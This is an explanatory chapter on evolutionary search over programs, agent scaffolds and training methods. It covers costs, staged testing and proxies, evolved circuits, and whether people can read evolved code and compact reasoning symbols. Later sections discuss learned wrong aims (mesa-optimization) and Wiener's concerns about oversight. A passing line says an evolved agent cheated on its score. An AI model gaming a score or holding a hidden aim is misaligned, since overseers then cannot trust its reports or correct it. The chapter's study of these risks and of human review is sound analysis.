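Proposing candidates usually means paying for calls to a language model. Scoring them can mean anything from running a short program to training a new network. Candidates that crash still cost money to write.

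### What published runs cost

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni and colleagues put the cost of an ADAS run at about $300 for 30 generations and estimate that the run scored about 50 scaffolds. They put the cost of ShinkaEvolve's best-known run, on packing circles, at about $12 for 150 programs. The DGM's run on SWE-bench took around two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it cost about $22,000.

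| Run | Candidates | Total cost | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, packing circles | 150 programs | $12 | $0.08 |
| ADAS, scaffolds | About 50 scored | $300 | $6 |
| DGM, SWE-bench | 80 coding agents | $22,000 | $275 |

Most of the DGM's money went to scoring agents. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, or nearly $6 a task. About half of the 80 children could still edit code and went on to attempt all 60 tasks, while the others stopped after ten. At that price, the tests come to about $16,600, three quarters of the total, not counting the extra 140 tasks for the best agents. Sixty Polyglot tasks cost only about $5 because the tasks are smaller and the agents used a cheaper model.

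Zhang and colleagues report in *Hyperagents* that 100 rounds of search on paper review and robot rewards took about 33 million tokens for proposing changes and 50.6 million for scoring. Scoring doesn't always take more tokens than proposing. Grading 100 olympiad solutions takes about 0.11 million, a third of what it takes to propose one new hyperagent. Writing six reward functions takes only 6,000 tokens, but to score each one the researchers had to train a simulated robot with it, and the token counts don't include that computation.

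A search can save money by testing each agent fewer times. The main experiments in *Mendel Gödel Machine* created 24 new agents and used only 200 task attempts to test them, about eight per agent. Even so, the SWE-bench search took 96 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the Polyglot search took 40 hours. Editing an agent used broadly as many tokens as attempting a task, so roughly nine tenths of the tokens went on the attempts used for scoring. The researchers say that the expense limited how many times they could repeat the search, which makes it harder to tell how much of the result was luck.

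Wang and colleagues ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the DGM for 800 task attempts each. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231. On Polyglot, they used 347 and 2,385. The researchers attribute the difference to better scheduling, since each processor in the Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new job as soon as it finishes the last one. The bill for the language models probably fell by much less, because both systems made the same number of attempts. A third system in the comparison kept running into errors after 360 attempts on SWE-bench and never recovered, so a search can also waste much of its budget.

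### Searching with fewer candidates

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of candidates, while FunSearch needed about a million. This difference matters most when scoring is slow. If scoring one candidate takes 100 processor-hours, scoring 5,000 takes 500,000 processor-hours and scoring a million takes 100 million. AlphaEvolve uses larger models, so each candidate takes more compute to generate, and the total compute for generating candidates falls by less than their number does.

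*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reduced the number further, to 150 programs for packing circles. If a new program's code is very similar to an earlier program's, a language model judges whether the difference matters, and the system discards the new program without running it if it doesn't. The system also tracks how much each of several language models has improved on earlier programs, giving disproportionate weight to large improvements. It calls the more successful models more often but still calls the others occasionally.

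Discarding near-copies saves money on scoring but adds to the cost of proposing candidates. This is worthwhile for coding agents, where each test costs $350, but it saves little money on circle packings, which a computer checks almost instantly. ShinkaEvolve's low count is also partly due to the hints that people put in its prompt.

The number of candidates is therefore an incomplete measure of cost. *ExpEvolve* (2026) limited each search to about 200 programs, including those that failed, but did not count ExpEvolve's calls to a language model to propose and judge ideas. Comparing systems under this limit shows which makes better use of its tests, but not which is cheaper to run.

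### Why scoring comes to dominate

A language model can write a new scaffold in a few calls, but testing it takes many more. When Lange and colleagues evolved scaffolds for competition mathematics, they tested each one three times on 30 questions and allowed up to ten calls per question, so testing one scaffold could take 900 calls. Coding tasks are even longer, because an agent may read many files and run a project's tests before it finishes.

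New training methods are the extreme case. A language model can propose a change to a training program in a page of code, but the only direct way to score the change is to train a network with it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. The table is based on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, and chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rent for $2.50 an hour.

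| Weights in the model | Chip-hours | Cost of one test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | $2 |
| 1 billion | 83 | $210 |
| 10 billion | 8,300 | $21,000 |
| 100 billion | 830,000 | $2.1 million |

A model with ten times as many weights also needs ten times as much text, so each test costs a hundred times as much. The computation in the last row would occupy 1,000 chips for about five weeks. At the same rates, the largest training run estimated by September 2025 would cost nearly $900 million. Zhang and colleagues say a system like the DGM could in principle rewrite its own training program, but leave this for later work because of the computation it would need.

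Time also limits the search. Even with enough machines to test a whole generation at once, the next generation has to wait for the results. The DGM worked on two SWE-bench agents at a time, so its 80 agents took 40 steps of about eight hours each. If each step took five weeks, 40 steps would take nearly four years.

### Testing in stages

AlphaEvolve and the DGM both save money by testing in stages, so that only candidates that pass a cheap test go on to more expensive ones. If three stages cost $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the candidates pass the first and second stages, the average cost of scoring is

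$$s_1 + q_1 s_2 + q_1 q_2 s_3$$

At $350 for 60 tasks, the DGM's stages of 10, 50 and 140 tasks cost about $58, $292 and $817 per agent. If half the agents pass the first stage and a tenth of those pass the second, the average cost per agent is about $245, compared with $1,167 for giving every agent all 200 tasks. Testing in stages also helps when scores are noisy, because the search can reserve repeated tests for the leading candidates. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that retesting only the top 20% of scaffolds costs half as much as testing all of them thoroughly.

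The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes this further by testing agents one task at a time. The DGM finishes an agent's batch before testing more promising ones, even if the agent has failed nine tasks in a row.

A short first stage of testing can reject good candidates. On Polyglot, a DGM agent had to solve at least five of the first ten tasks before it could attempt the next 50. If the tasks are equally hard and their results independent, an agent that solves 40% of tasks on average passes only 37% of the time. An agent that fails may still become a parent, because the DGM keeps every working agent, but a search that discards failures would lose it.

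The early tasks can also be unrepresentative. The first ten SWE-bench tasks all come from Django, a framework for building websites, and the next 50 come from Django and one other project, although the whole benchmark covers twelve projects. An agent whose changes helped only with other projects would look no better than its parent.

### When a cheap test ranks candidates wrongly

A proxy is a test that takes less compute and stands in for the one that matters. For training methods, the usual proxy is to train a small model on less data. Selection depends only on how the methods rank, so a proxy doesn't have to predict their final scores accurately. However, the ranking can change with model size.

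Suppose a model with 100 million weights has an error of 3.00 with method A and 3.05 with method B. Each tenfold increase in size reduces the error by 0.25 with A and by 0.30 with B. The methods tie at a billion weights, and B is better at ten billion. A search that tests only the smallest model will choose A. Testing each method at two or three sizes can reveal that B improves faster, but only if the measurements are precise enough to detect such small differences.

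Such reversals occur. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with the convolutional networks that were then standard for recognising images. The transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on about 1.3 million images, but better after training on 300 million. A search that used the smaller collection as its proxy could have discarded the transformers.

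A coding agent's score is itself a proxy if the aim is to find agents that will have good descendants. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the DGM's scores matched the best results among each agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match. If two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of $r$, the chance that they agree about which of two agents is better is

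$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A proxy with a correlation of 0.29 ranks two agents correctly 59% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure, based on an agent's whole clade (the agent and its descendants), had a correlation of 0.78 on SWE-bench, which raises this to 78%. The measure uses results the search already has, so it needs no extra evaluations.

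### Evolution or gradients?

When the candidates are a network's weights, gradient descent gets much more information from each test than evolutionary search does. A test that calculates the gradient takes about three times as much computation as just running the network, but it shows how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. For a model with a billion weights, that gives a billion numbers per test, compared with the single score from an evolutionary test.

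This is why random search slows down as the number of weights grows. With two weights, a random change has a good chance of pointing roughly in the best direction. With a billion, almost every random change is nearly at right angles to it. If an evolution strategy combines the scores of $N$ noisy copies of a network with $n$ weights, and $n$ is much larger than $N$, the share of its step that points in the best direction is typically about

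$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{n}}$$

For 30 copies and a billion weights, this is about 0.00017. In the worst case, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the number of weights.

The experiments of Qiu and colleagues worked with 30 copies, though by that reasoning they should have been hopeless. They probably worked because a trained language model already has most of the abilities it needs, so only a small number of combinations of weights matter for a new task. In 2023, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues proved for a closely related method that the slowdown can depend on this smaller number instead of the total number of weights. Their method also needs no more memory than running the model. On a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, it could train a model with 30 billion weights, while a standard gradient method was limited to 2.7 billion.

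Evolution strategies are also easy to spread over many machines. Each machine can recreate the others' random noise from a short code, so the machines only have to exchange scores. Salimans and colleagues used 1,440 processor cores to teach a simulated human figure to walk in ten minutes. In late 2025, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues reported a way to make evolution about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models when the population is large. They build the noise for each table of weights from two much thinner tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, this can take as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Each test then takes less computation, but it still returns only a score.

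Evolution strategies can therefore refine large language models, but the conflicting comparisons with GRPO don't show that they do it better than gradient methods. Abdi and colleagues found that evolution changed far more of the weights than GRPO did, and by much larger amounts. This is expected from the geometry, since nearly all of each evolutionary step points in directions that don't help with the task. Movement in those directions may be harmless on the task but damage other abilities, which could explain why one of their models got worse at an unrelated test.

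Evolution is the sensible choice when there is no usable gradient and scoring takes little enough compute to test many candidates in parallel. Code and prompts usually have no usable gradient, and neither do models available only through a company's servers, because users can't see the weights. Where gradients exist, it is usually better to use them to train the weights and evolve only the parts they can't optimize. AlphaEvolve, for example, evolved a program that used gradient descent to find ways of multiplying matrices.

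### What $10 million would buy

Suppose a company has $10 million to spend on one search. The first row below uses ShinkaEvolve's cost per program. The others assume that proposing a candidate costs $5 and that every candidate gets the full test.

| Candidate | Cost of scoring | Candidates for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Program for packing circles | Almost nothing | 125 million |
| Coding agent, tested on 60 SWE-bench tasks | $350 | 28,000 |
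| Training method, tested on a model with 100 billion weights | $2.1 million | 4 |

This budget is ample for a search over scaffolds. It would pay for about 350 times as many agents as the DGM created, and more with cheaper models. The fixed model's abilities would still limit the search.

For whole AI systems, the same money buys almost no search. It covers tests of only four training methods. Choosing the best of them supplies at most two bits of information and leaves no money for a second generation. Even if proposing new methods were free, the budget would not cover a fifth test. A company could instead evolve parts that it can score separately, as Google did when it evolved a faster way to divide up one operation in training Gemini. The evaluator only had to time that operation for each candidate, not train a new model.

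To improve the training method itself, the company would have to test most candidates on smaller models. It could test 10,000 methods on models with a billion weights, the best 100 on models with ten billion, and the best two on models with 100 billion. Each stage would cost between $2 million and $4.2 million, for a total of about $8.4 million, while testing all 10,000 methods at full size would cost about $21 billion. But the first stage would discard 99% of the methods after testing them on models a hundredth of the final size, so it would probably miss any method whose advantage appears only in large models.

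## Can people understand what the search produces?

A search can test 10,000 candidates using only a score for each. Nobody has to read a candidate before the search keeps it, so the designers may know exactly how well the winner performs without knowing how it works.

### Thompson's circuit

The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex and described in 1996 in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. The circuit had to distinguish a tone that repeated 1,000 times a second from one that repeated 10,000 times a second. Its output was supposed to stay at five volts for one tone and at zero for the other.

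Thompson used a chip with a grid of 64 by 64 small logic cells. Loading new settings onto the chip changes what each cell calculates and which neighbours it connects to. He let the search choose the settings for a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which were encoded in 1,800 binary digits. The task would have been easy with a clock to time the waves, but the circuit had none. A cell reacts in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

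The search loaded each candidate onto the real chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of tone and compared the average output voltages for the two tones. With 50 candidates per generation, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit of the first generation put out five volts regardless of the input. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input, and by generation 2,800 it had only one visible fault. The last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. In earlier experiments, Thompson had scored only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold. Those searches failed, which fits the rule that partial progress has to raise the score.

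Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Only about half had any path of wires to the output. A program held cells at constant values one after another, and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Fixing any of the remaining 32 cells made the circuit worse, even though some had no connection through which they could affect the output. One of these calculated a result that no other cell received, but the circuit worked much less well when Thompson held that result constant. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he didn't establish which.

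The circuit also depended on the chip's temperature and on which part of the chip it occupied. During the search the temperature had stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the fast tone kept dropping briefly to zero. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows on a cool evening, the output for the slow tone flickered. He also loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip. The previously best circuit scored about 7% lower there, although another was almost perfect, and 100 more generations restored full performance. Thompson expected trouble on a second chip too, because no two chips are exactly alike, but he didn't test one in this experiment. He planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and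 voltages.

### Selection doesn't reward clarity

Designing this circuit on paper would require equations for every interaction between its pieces of metal and silicon. That isn't practical, so engineers divide a system into parts they can understand separately and limit how the parts affect each other. In a system of 32 parts, for example, any of 496 pairs might interact. If an engineer arranges the parts in four blocks of eight and lets each pair of blocks communicate through only one connection, there are only 118 possible interactions to check.

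These limits help the engineer but don't necessarily improve the circuit. Thompson's search tested whole circuits and didn't need the limits, so it could use effects that an engineer would have tried to eliminate. That may be why the circuit needed so few cells. In general, selection keeps whatever scores well, so a design that people can understand has no advantage over one they can't unless clarity affects the score.

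### Reading evolved code

Evolved code is much easier to understand than Thompson's circuit. A programming language imposes the kind of limits that engineers use, so one line can't affect another through the power supply. A language model also usually writes code in the style of the human programmers it learned from.

The FunSearch researchers learned from the programs it produced. Besides the symmetry that led them to better cap sets, they noticed how one evolved program packed items into bins. It chose the fullest bin with room for an item only when the item fitted very tightly, and otherwise left more space, which avoids small gaps that nothing will ever fill. People can apply that idea without running the program, but they would not have learned it from a list of where each item went.

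However, being able to read each program isn't enough to follow a whole search. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) showed a ShinkaEvolve run with 50 programs to eight engineers and researchers who read code well. One complained that "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". Two said the most helpful part was the language model's short descriptions of its own changes, which were easy to miss in the display. The team then built a tool that shows the ideas in these descriptions and lets people compare programs and intervene in the search. In a study with 12 people, the tool improved understanding and reduced mental workload compared with ShinkaEvolve's own display.

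A model's description of its code gives the intended behavior, which may differ from what the code does. For example, Organon's agent wrote a rule that was intended to keep its best candidates but kept the worst.

Code that does nothing makes a program harder to read. In Avida, for example, the longest program that evolved the EQU function didn't need most of its instructions to perform it, and reading them doesn't show which ones matter. Deleting each part in turn and retesting the program shows which parts affect the score. Thompson did much the same when he held cells constant.

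But code that does nothing in the tests can still affect what the program does elsewhere. Suppose a rule for the counter game has a special case for piles of more than 12, and the evaluator never uses such piles. The case doesn't affect the score, so selection can't remove mistakes from it, and they can accumulate unnoticed until someone plays with 13 counters. Deleting idle code before using a program therefore makes it shorter and safer, as long as the program doesn't need that code in situations nobody tested.

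### Following the family tree

If an archive records each candidate's parent, people can also understand the winning program by going back through its ancestors to see which changes raised the score. Sakana AI's researchers used such a record to discover that an agent had cheated.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 121 searches, covering 10,672 different programs. The winning program was typically only six changes away from the starting program in mathematics and four in programming contests. Most of the other programs were on branches that did not lead to the winner, so a reader can ignore them when tracing how it arose.

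About 30% of the lines that the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common kind of change adjusted numbers in the code, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score. In mathematics, the best program typically had a third more lines and 70% more numerical constants than the starting program. Constants are hard to interpret because a reader can see that a program multiplies something by 0.37 but not why 0.37 works.

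To find out why a change helped, researchers can undo part of it. If a child scores 8 points more than its parent and differs from it in three places, they can change one place at a time back to the parent's version and test each result. Pelleriti and colleagues provide software for such experiments. The software can also repeat the original request to the language model to see whether the improvement was a fluke.

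The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Changing "buy if the price is below average" to "buy if the price is above average" replaces one word and reverses every decision. Siper and colleagues compared how much of the code in their trading rules changed with how many decisions changed. The rank correlation was 0.44 for random changes to code and 0.88 when a language model made the changes in English and then translated them into code. Searching in ordinary language may therefore make changes easier to judge at a glance, at least for simple rules.

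### Symbols selected for brevity

Thompson's search neither rewarded nor penalized clarity. Some searches do penalize it, because they favor brevity and clear explanations take more words. For example, in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) evolved compact systems of symbols for language models to reason in.

1. A language model reads dozens of solved problems and invents a set of symbols, with rules for using them.
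2. The model solves new problems with each of about 100 such systems.
3. The search picks out correct solutions, and among those it prefers the shortest.
4. The model sees these solutions and the systems that produced them, and writes improved systems. The best existing ones survive unchanged.

After five generations, the model can choose one or more systems for each new problem. The table compares this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

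| Model and test | Step by step | Evolved symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 89.3% with 845 tokens | 89.4% with 206 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 87.2% with 878 tokens | 86.8% with 257 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, science (GPQA) | 49.1% with 1,085 tokens | 47.7% with 228 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version), competition mathematics (AIME) | 86.2% with 8,190 tokens | 82.5% with 2,979 tokens |

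The symbols eliminated most of the text with little loss of accuracy, except in competition mathematics. This reduction covers only the model's output, not the instructions for the symbols, which add 500 to 2,000 tokens to its input.

One evolved system uses A for "assume", D for "define" and R for "reason". Its instructions include an example in which hydrogen and oxygen form water. The solution lists 2 grams of hydrogen and 32 grams of oxygen, then "R: Stoichiometry" (the calculation of quantities in a reaction), and gives 36 grams of water as the answer. That is impossible, because only 34 grams went in. The correct answer is 18 grams, since there is only enough hydrogen to use half the oxygen.

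A reader can therefore still understand these symbols well enough to catch a mistake. But "R: Stoichiometry" names a method without showing the calculation, so the reader has to guess what went wrong. Selection for short answers removes the words a person would need to check a step, if the model can work without them.

The symbols are probably readable because the model borrowed them from human notation and had only five generations to change them. Longer selection could make them harder to read. Pei and colleagues warn that compact reasoning may be harder for people to audit, and suggest having a smaller model write a readable explanation alongside it. That would help only if the explanation matched the reasoning. Even a model's full written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached an answer, and a second model's explanation is further removed from that process.

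Designers could instead make clarity part of the score, for example by requiring a person or another model to find planted errors in the reasoning. This would make solutions longer, and a faulty test of clarity would reward text that only looked clear.

### Trusting a result without understanding it

People don't always need to understand a result in order to trust it. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices forms 48 products. In each one, it multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the 48 products. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ stand for these three sets of weights, the method is correct if

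$$\sum_{r=1}^{48} u_{r,i}\,v_{r,j}\,w_{r,k} = t_{ijk}$$

for every $i$, $j$ and $k$ from 1 to 16. Here $t_{ijk}$ is 1 if entry $i$ of the first matrix times entry $j$ of the second belongs in entry $k$ of the answer, and 0 otherwise. That makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check exactly in a moment. If they all hold, the method works for every pair of 4×4 matrices, including all those nobody has tried. It doesn't matter that nobody knows why 48 products are enough.

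A general reasoner has no such list of equations. People can only test it on a sample of tasks. If it gets all of 3,000 randomly chosen tasks right, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of the same kind. The calculation doesn't apply to tasks of a different kind, just as 5,000 generations of tests near 31 °C didn't show what would happen at 43 °C.

Understanding helps in these cases. Thompson knew that the circuit had no clock and could measure time only by the physical behaviour of its parts. That behaviour changes with temperature, so even before he switched on the light bulb, he had reason to expect that heat would cause faults. A general reasoner will face many situations that its designers never tested, so they have to rely more on understanding how it works.

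### Does selection determine what a system aims for?

One reason good behaviour in tests may not carry over is that a system might pursue an aim of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on a goal represented inside it. Most trained systems needn't be optimizers, just as a bottle cap designed by a person can keep water in without searching for ways to do so. But training may produce an optimizer if searching for good plans helps a system do well.

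The argument then runs as follows.

1. Training selects systems by how they behave on the training tasks.
2. Different inner aims can lead to the same behaviour on those tasks.
3. Selection can't tell such aims apart, so it may keep a system with the wrong one.
4. In a new situation the aims may call for different actions, and the system will competently pursue the one it has.

Suppose a program learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things. Both aims earn a perfect score, so selection doesn't show which one the program has. In a maze with blue doors and red chairs, a program that looks for red things would skilfully find the chairs.

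Human beings are the usual example. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but the desires they evolved were mostly for other things, including sex. For most of history sex led to children, so the difference hardly mattered. With contraception, people can satisfy the desire for sex without having children. Hubinger and colleagues use the broader example of deciding not to have children, and say they mean evolution only as an analogy.

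Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) replies that present AI training differs too much from evolution for this kind of comparison. Evolution could change only genes, which influence how a brain learns, and couldn't control the experience that gave each person most of their knowledge and values. AI training directly changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour, so it is more like a person's learning than like evolution. Engineers can also respond faster than evolution. They can add blue doors to a model's training the same day they notice that it looks for red chairs, whereas evolution has had only a few generations to respond to modern contraceptives.

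This reply weakens the analogy considerably, so we can't conclude from contraception that AI systems will probably acquire the wrong aims. But the maze example doesn't depend on evolution, and direct changes to the weights don't distinguish between two aims that require the same behaviour on every training task. The risk depends on whether the training tasks are varied enough to separate the aims, and on which aim a network tends to learn when they aren't. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the conditions under which training produces inner optimizers are very poorly understood.

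### Aims in an evolved scaffold

Both arguments look different when the search evolves a scaffold and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Some evolved scaffolds are clearly optimizers in Hubinger's sense. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine makes several attempts at a task and uses a language model to choose the best one. Nobody designed the search to produce an optimizer, and the agent's selection criterion is slightly different from the search's. The search rewarded agents whose programs passed the tests, while the agent picks whichever attempt the language model rates best.

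Here, however, people can read the goal because it is written in one of the scaffold's prompts. If a prompt contained an instruction to choose the attempt most likely to impress a reviewer, someone could notice and change it. A goal hidden in billions of weights would be much harder to find and correct, though people still can't tell from the scaffold how the model will interpret the prompt.

Pope's reply is also weaker here, because searching for a scaffold resembles biological evolution more than ordinary training does. The search selects instructions by their results, and those instructions then shape what a separate learner does. But the comparison with evolution has a different weakness, because the model learned nearly everything it knows before the search began. The search can't give the model's weights a new aim, but it can put the model in situations its developers never tested,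 such as weeks of unsupervised work, where an unwanted aim already in the weights might begin to affect its behavior.

A readable scaffold therefore gives only partial protection, because designers also need to know how the model behaves when the scaffold gives it more time, tools or freedom. If the search evolves the weights themselves, as in the experiments with evolution strategies, the inner-aims argument applies fully and designers have no readable program to inspect.

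### Wiener's warning

Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often know little about what went on inside it. Wiener added in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might also understand a machine too late. He accepted that they might eventually understand anything it does, but it works so much faster than they do that they may not understand it until long after it has finished, when their criticism is no longer useful. He argued that people can prevent disasters only if their understanding keeps pace with the machine's performance.

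People who can switch the machine off also need to know when to do it. Wiener compared its overseers to a patient whose muscles work but who can't feel where his legs are, so he falls because he doesn't know when to correct his balance. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner could stop it at any time, but might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

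The same problem arises in evolutionary search. Suppose a search writes 1,000 programs a day and a person needs 20 minutes to understand one. Reading a single day's output would take about 42 working days. If the person waits for the winner and reads only the changes that led to it, say six, that takes two hours. Waiting works when candidates can do no harm during the search, as in packing circles, but not when an agent acts on real systems while it rewrites itself, because a version nobody has read yet may cause harm.

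One remedy is to pause the search for human review. Some experts whom Liang and colleagues interviewed wanted the level of automation to depend on the problem, and one suggested letting the search run on its own, with checkpoints where a person can step in. A designer could require someone to read each new version before it gets access to anything outside the test environment. If reading a version takes two hours and producing it takes ten minutes, the review makes each step thirteen times as long.
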